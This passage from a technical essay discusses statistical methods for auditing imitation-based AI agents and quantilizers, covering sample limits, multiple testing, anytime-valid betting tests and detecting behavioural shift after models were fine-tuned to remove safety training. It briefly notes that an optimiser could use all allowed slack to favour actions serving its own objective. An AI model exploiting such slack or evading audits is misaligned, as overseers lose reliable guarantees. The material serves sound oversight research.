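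There is an even stronger result for differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record in a database alter the probability of every event by at most a fixed factor, just as $K$ limits the ratio for every event. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of samples can verify this if the tester knows nothing else about the algorithm. The reason is easy to see with an imitator that takes some action once in a million decisions. If people also take it once in a million, the ratio is 1, and if they take it once in a trillion, the ratio is a million. Telling these cases apart requires on the order of a million human trials, and there may always be a rarer action that requires more.

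Gilbert and McMillan find that a finite test becomes possible if the tester has a description of the distributions, which may be wrong, and every outcome has some minimum probability. Their test needs a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so it would be useless for long texts. A finite test is also possible with some slack $\delta$, so that the requirement becomes $m(x)\le K\,h(x)+\delta$ for every event. The quantilizer's limit is then

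$$Q(A)\le\frac{K\,h(x)+\delta}{q}.$$

To keep the extra term below one in 100,000 at $q=0.01$, $\delta$ must be below one in ten million. Measuring $\delta$ that precisely could take around $10^{14}$ samples in the worst case. A larger $\delta$ is risky because an optimiser may use all of that slack to make the actions that best serve its objective more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that may move only a limited total amount of probability away from a base policy. Even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted person, only actions that are optimal for the agent's utility function become more likely.

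A completed check therefore loses part of the quantilizer's appeal, which was that its original guarantee covered any harm. The measured factor covers only the events that investigators thought to name.

### Testing many events

Naming more events helps, but it also creates more chances for error. If an imitator is accurate on 100 events and investigators test each one at the 5 per cent level, about five events will wrongly seem overstated. They can avoid this by dividing the 5 per cent among the events. For each event, a study with no instances must then satisfy

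$$(1-m)^n\le\frac{0.05}{100}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\approx\frac{\log 2000}{m}=\frac{7.6}{m}.$$

This is about two and a half times the usual $3/m$. For an imitator rate of 10 per cent, the exact requirement is 73 trials instead of 29. One trial can count towards every event that is possible in its context, so 73 trials might be enough for all 100 events. If each event needs its own contexts, the total is 7,300 trials, which would take about seven months of full-time work at ten minutes per trial.

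A pass doesn't need the correction if the imitator has to pass on every event. A bad imitator overstates the probability of at least one event, and its chance of passing on that event is at most 5 per cent, however many others are tested. But with 200 trials per event and a limit of $K=2$, even an accurate imitator has only about one chance in five million of passing on all of 100 independent events, although its chance on each is 86 per cent. Raising its chance of passing on all 100 to 95 per cent takes roughly 700 trials per event.

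### Stopping early

Human trials are expensive, so investigators will want to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) warns that this raises the false positive rate of tests designed for a fixed sample size.

Even if an imitator exactly matches a human rate of 10 per cent, investigators can wrongly fail it if they check after every trial and stop as soon as the ordinary test puts $h$ below 10 per cent. They can stop after 29 trials with no events, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four. The chance of stopping at one of these points is 11 per cent, and the chance of wrongly failing the imitator keeps rising if they continue. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), ordinary intervals that are recalculated as data arrive are certain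 to contradict each other eventually.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method based on betting that remains valid whenever the investigators stop. To test whether the human rate is at least 10 per cent, they could start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the rate is really 1 per cent. After each trial, they multiply the money by the outcome's probability at 1 per cent divided by its probability at 10 per cent:

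- if the person does not take the action, the money grows by a factor of $0.99/0.90=1.1$;
- if the person takes it, the money shrinks by a factor of $0.01/0.10=0.1$.

At a true rate of 10 per cent, the average factor is $0.9\times1.1+0.1\times0.1=1$, so the bet is fair. At higher rates it loses money on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most one in 20, so investigators can fail the imitator as soon as the total reaches 20 times the starting amount. If no events occur, this takes 32 trials, only three more than the fixed test.

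The same method can also establish a pass. To rule out a human rate of 5 per cent or less, investigators bet that the rate is 10 per cent. Each event then doubles the money, and each trial without one reduces it by about 5 per cent. If the imitator is accurate, the total reaches 20 times the starting stake after about 150 trials on average.

Investigators who want a running interval can spread the bet evenly over all possible rates. After $n$ trials with $k$ events, the money won against a candidate rate $h$ is

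$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}h^k(1-h)^{n-k}}.$$

The interval contains every $h$ for which this is below 20. *Universal Inference* (2019) calls a series of such intervals a confidence sequence. All of them are valid at once, which makes each one wider. With 20 events in 200 trials, the lower bound falls from 6.7 to 4.3 per cent, and the limit on the overstatement ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.3. With no events in 90 trials, the upper bound rises from 3.3 to 8 per cent, so the investigators could no longer claim a threefold overstatement. When they know in advance what rate they want to rule out, the targeted bet needs far fewer trials.

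*Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains that after an inconclusive result, a second team can run a follow-up study and multiply the two totals. If the first study ended with 4 and the second with 6, the product would be 24, which is enough for a decision. For investigators who have to estimate both rates as they go, *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) provides exact tests of whether the two rates are equal. The paper leaves tests of specific differences between the rates for later work.

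Betting also lets investigators choose each new context based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but only 58 per cent in its worst category. An automated auditor learned to focus on the weak categories and detected the failure with fewer notes than most strategies fixed in advance. In simulations, an auditor given the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 observations. These failures were far more common than a typical tail event.

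The system often passed when the search strategy was bad at finding its weakness. Zhou and colleagues treat a pass as a statement about one search, and prove that it certifies the whole system only if that search would eventually find any failing group that existed. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare such a pass before the search has used up a budget set in advance. The same caution applies when investigators search an imitator's outputs for overstated actions and find none.

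### When the imitator or the utility function changes

A pass applies to one imitator and one set of events. In the example with bonds and options, a utility function that ranks options highest would expose the imitator's fiftyfold error at every decision, while one that ranks bonds highest never would. Changing the utility function changes which actions are in the top fraction, so designers need to check the new ones.

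Retraining changes $m$, and in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use a betting method to test whether an updated model still behaves like a version that has already passed an evaluation. Both models answer the same prompts, an automatic judge scores the answers, and a small neural network learns from past scores how to bet on the next ones. An adjustable tolerance allows for harmless changes. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved each at ten stages. For Llama3-8B, the test detected almost 80 per cent of the changes even at the stages closest to the original, using up to 2,000 samples. It raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time.

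That test detects broad shifts in behaviour. If retraining raised the rate of a dangerous action from one in a million to one in 10,000, 2,000 samples from the new model would still have an 82 per cent chance of containing no instance. It is safer to measure $m$ again for every named event and compare it with the existing bounds on $h$. New human trials are needed only where the old ones do not cover the new imitator's tail actions.

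### Do people act normally in a test?

All the intervals above describe what people do in the study, which may differ from what they do at work. People who know that researchers are watching may be more careful, and a good imitator may then fail the check. People may also gamble more freely in a simulation, which investigators have to use because they can't let participants lose a real pension fund. If traders take the action 2 per cent of the time at work but 10 per cent in the study, an imitator with a rate of 10 per cent will appear to match them, although its true overstatement ratio is 5. Running more trials would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

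Real stakes would help, such as pay that depends on results, although a bonus that rewards only gains would itself encourage gambling. Investigators can also check whether the study distorts common actions. If traders put a fifth of the fund into one position in 30 per cent of recorded decisions but 45 per cent of decisions in the study, the study is making them bolder. Similar rates for common actions would be reassuring, but rare and reckless actions may depend more on whether the consequences are real.

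Some situations are hard to recreate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients need. For such work, records of what people did when they didn't know they would be studied may be better evidence than a new trial. Investigators would have to keep those records out of the imitator's training data and have enough of them to contain the rare action.
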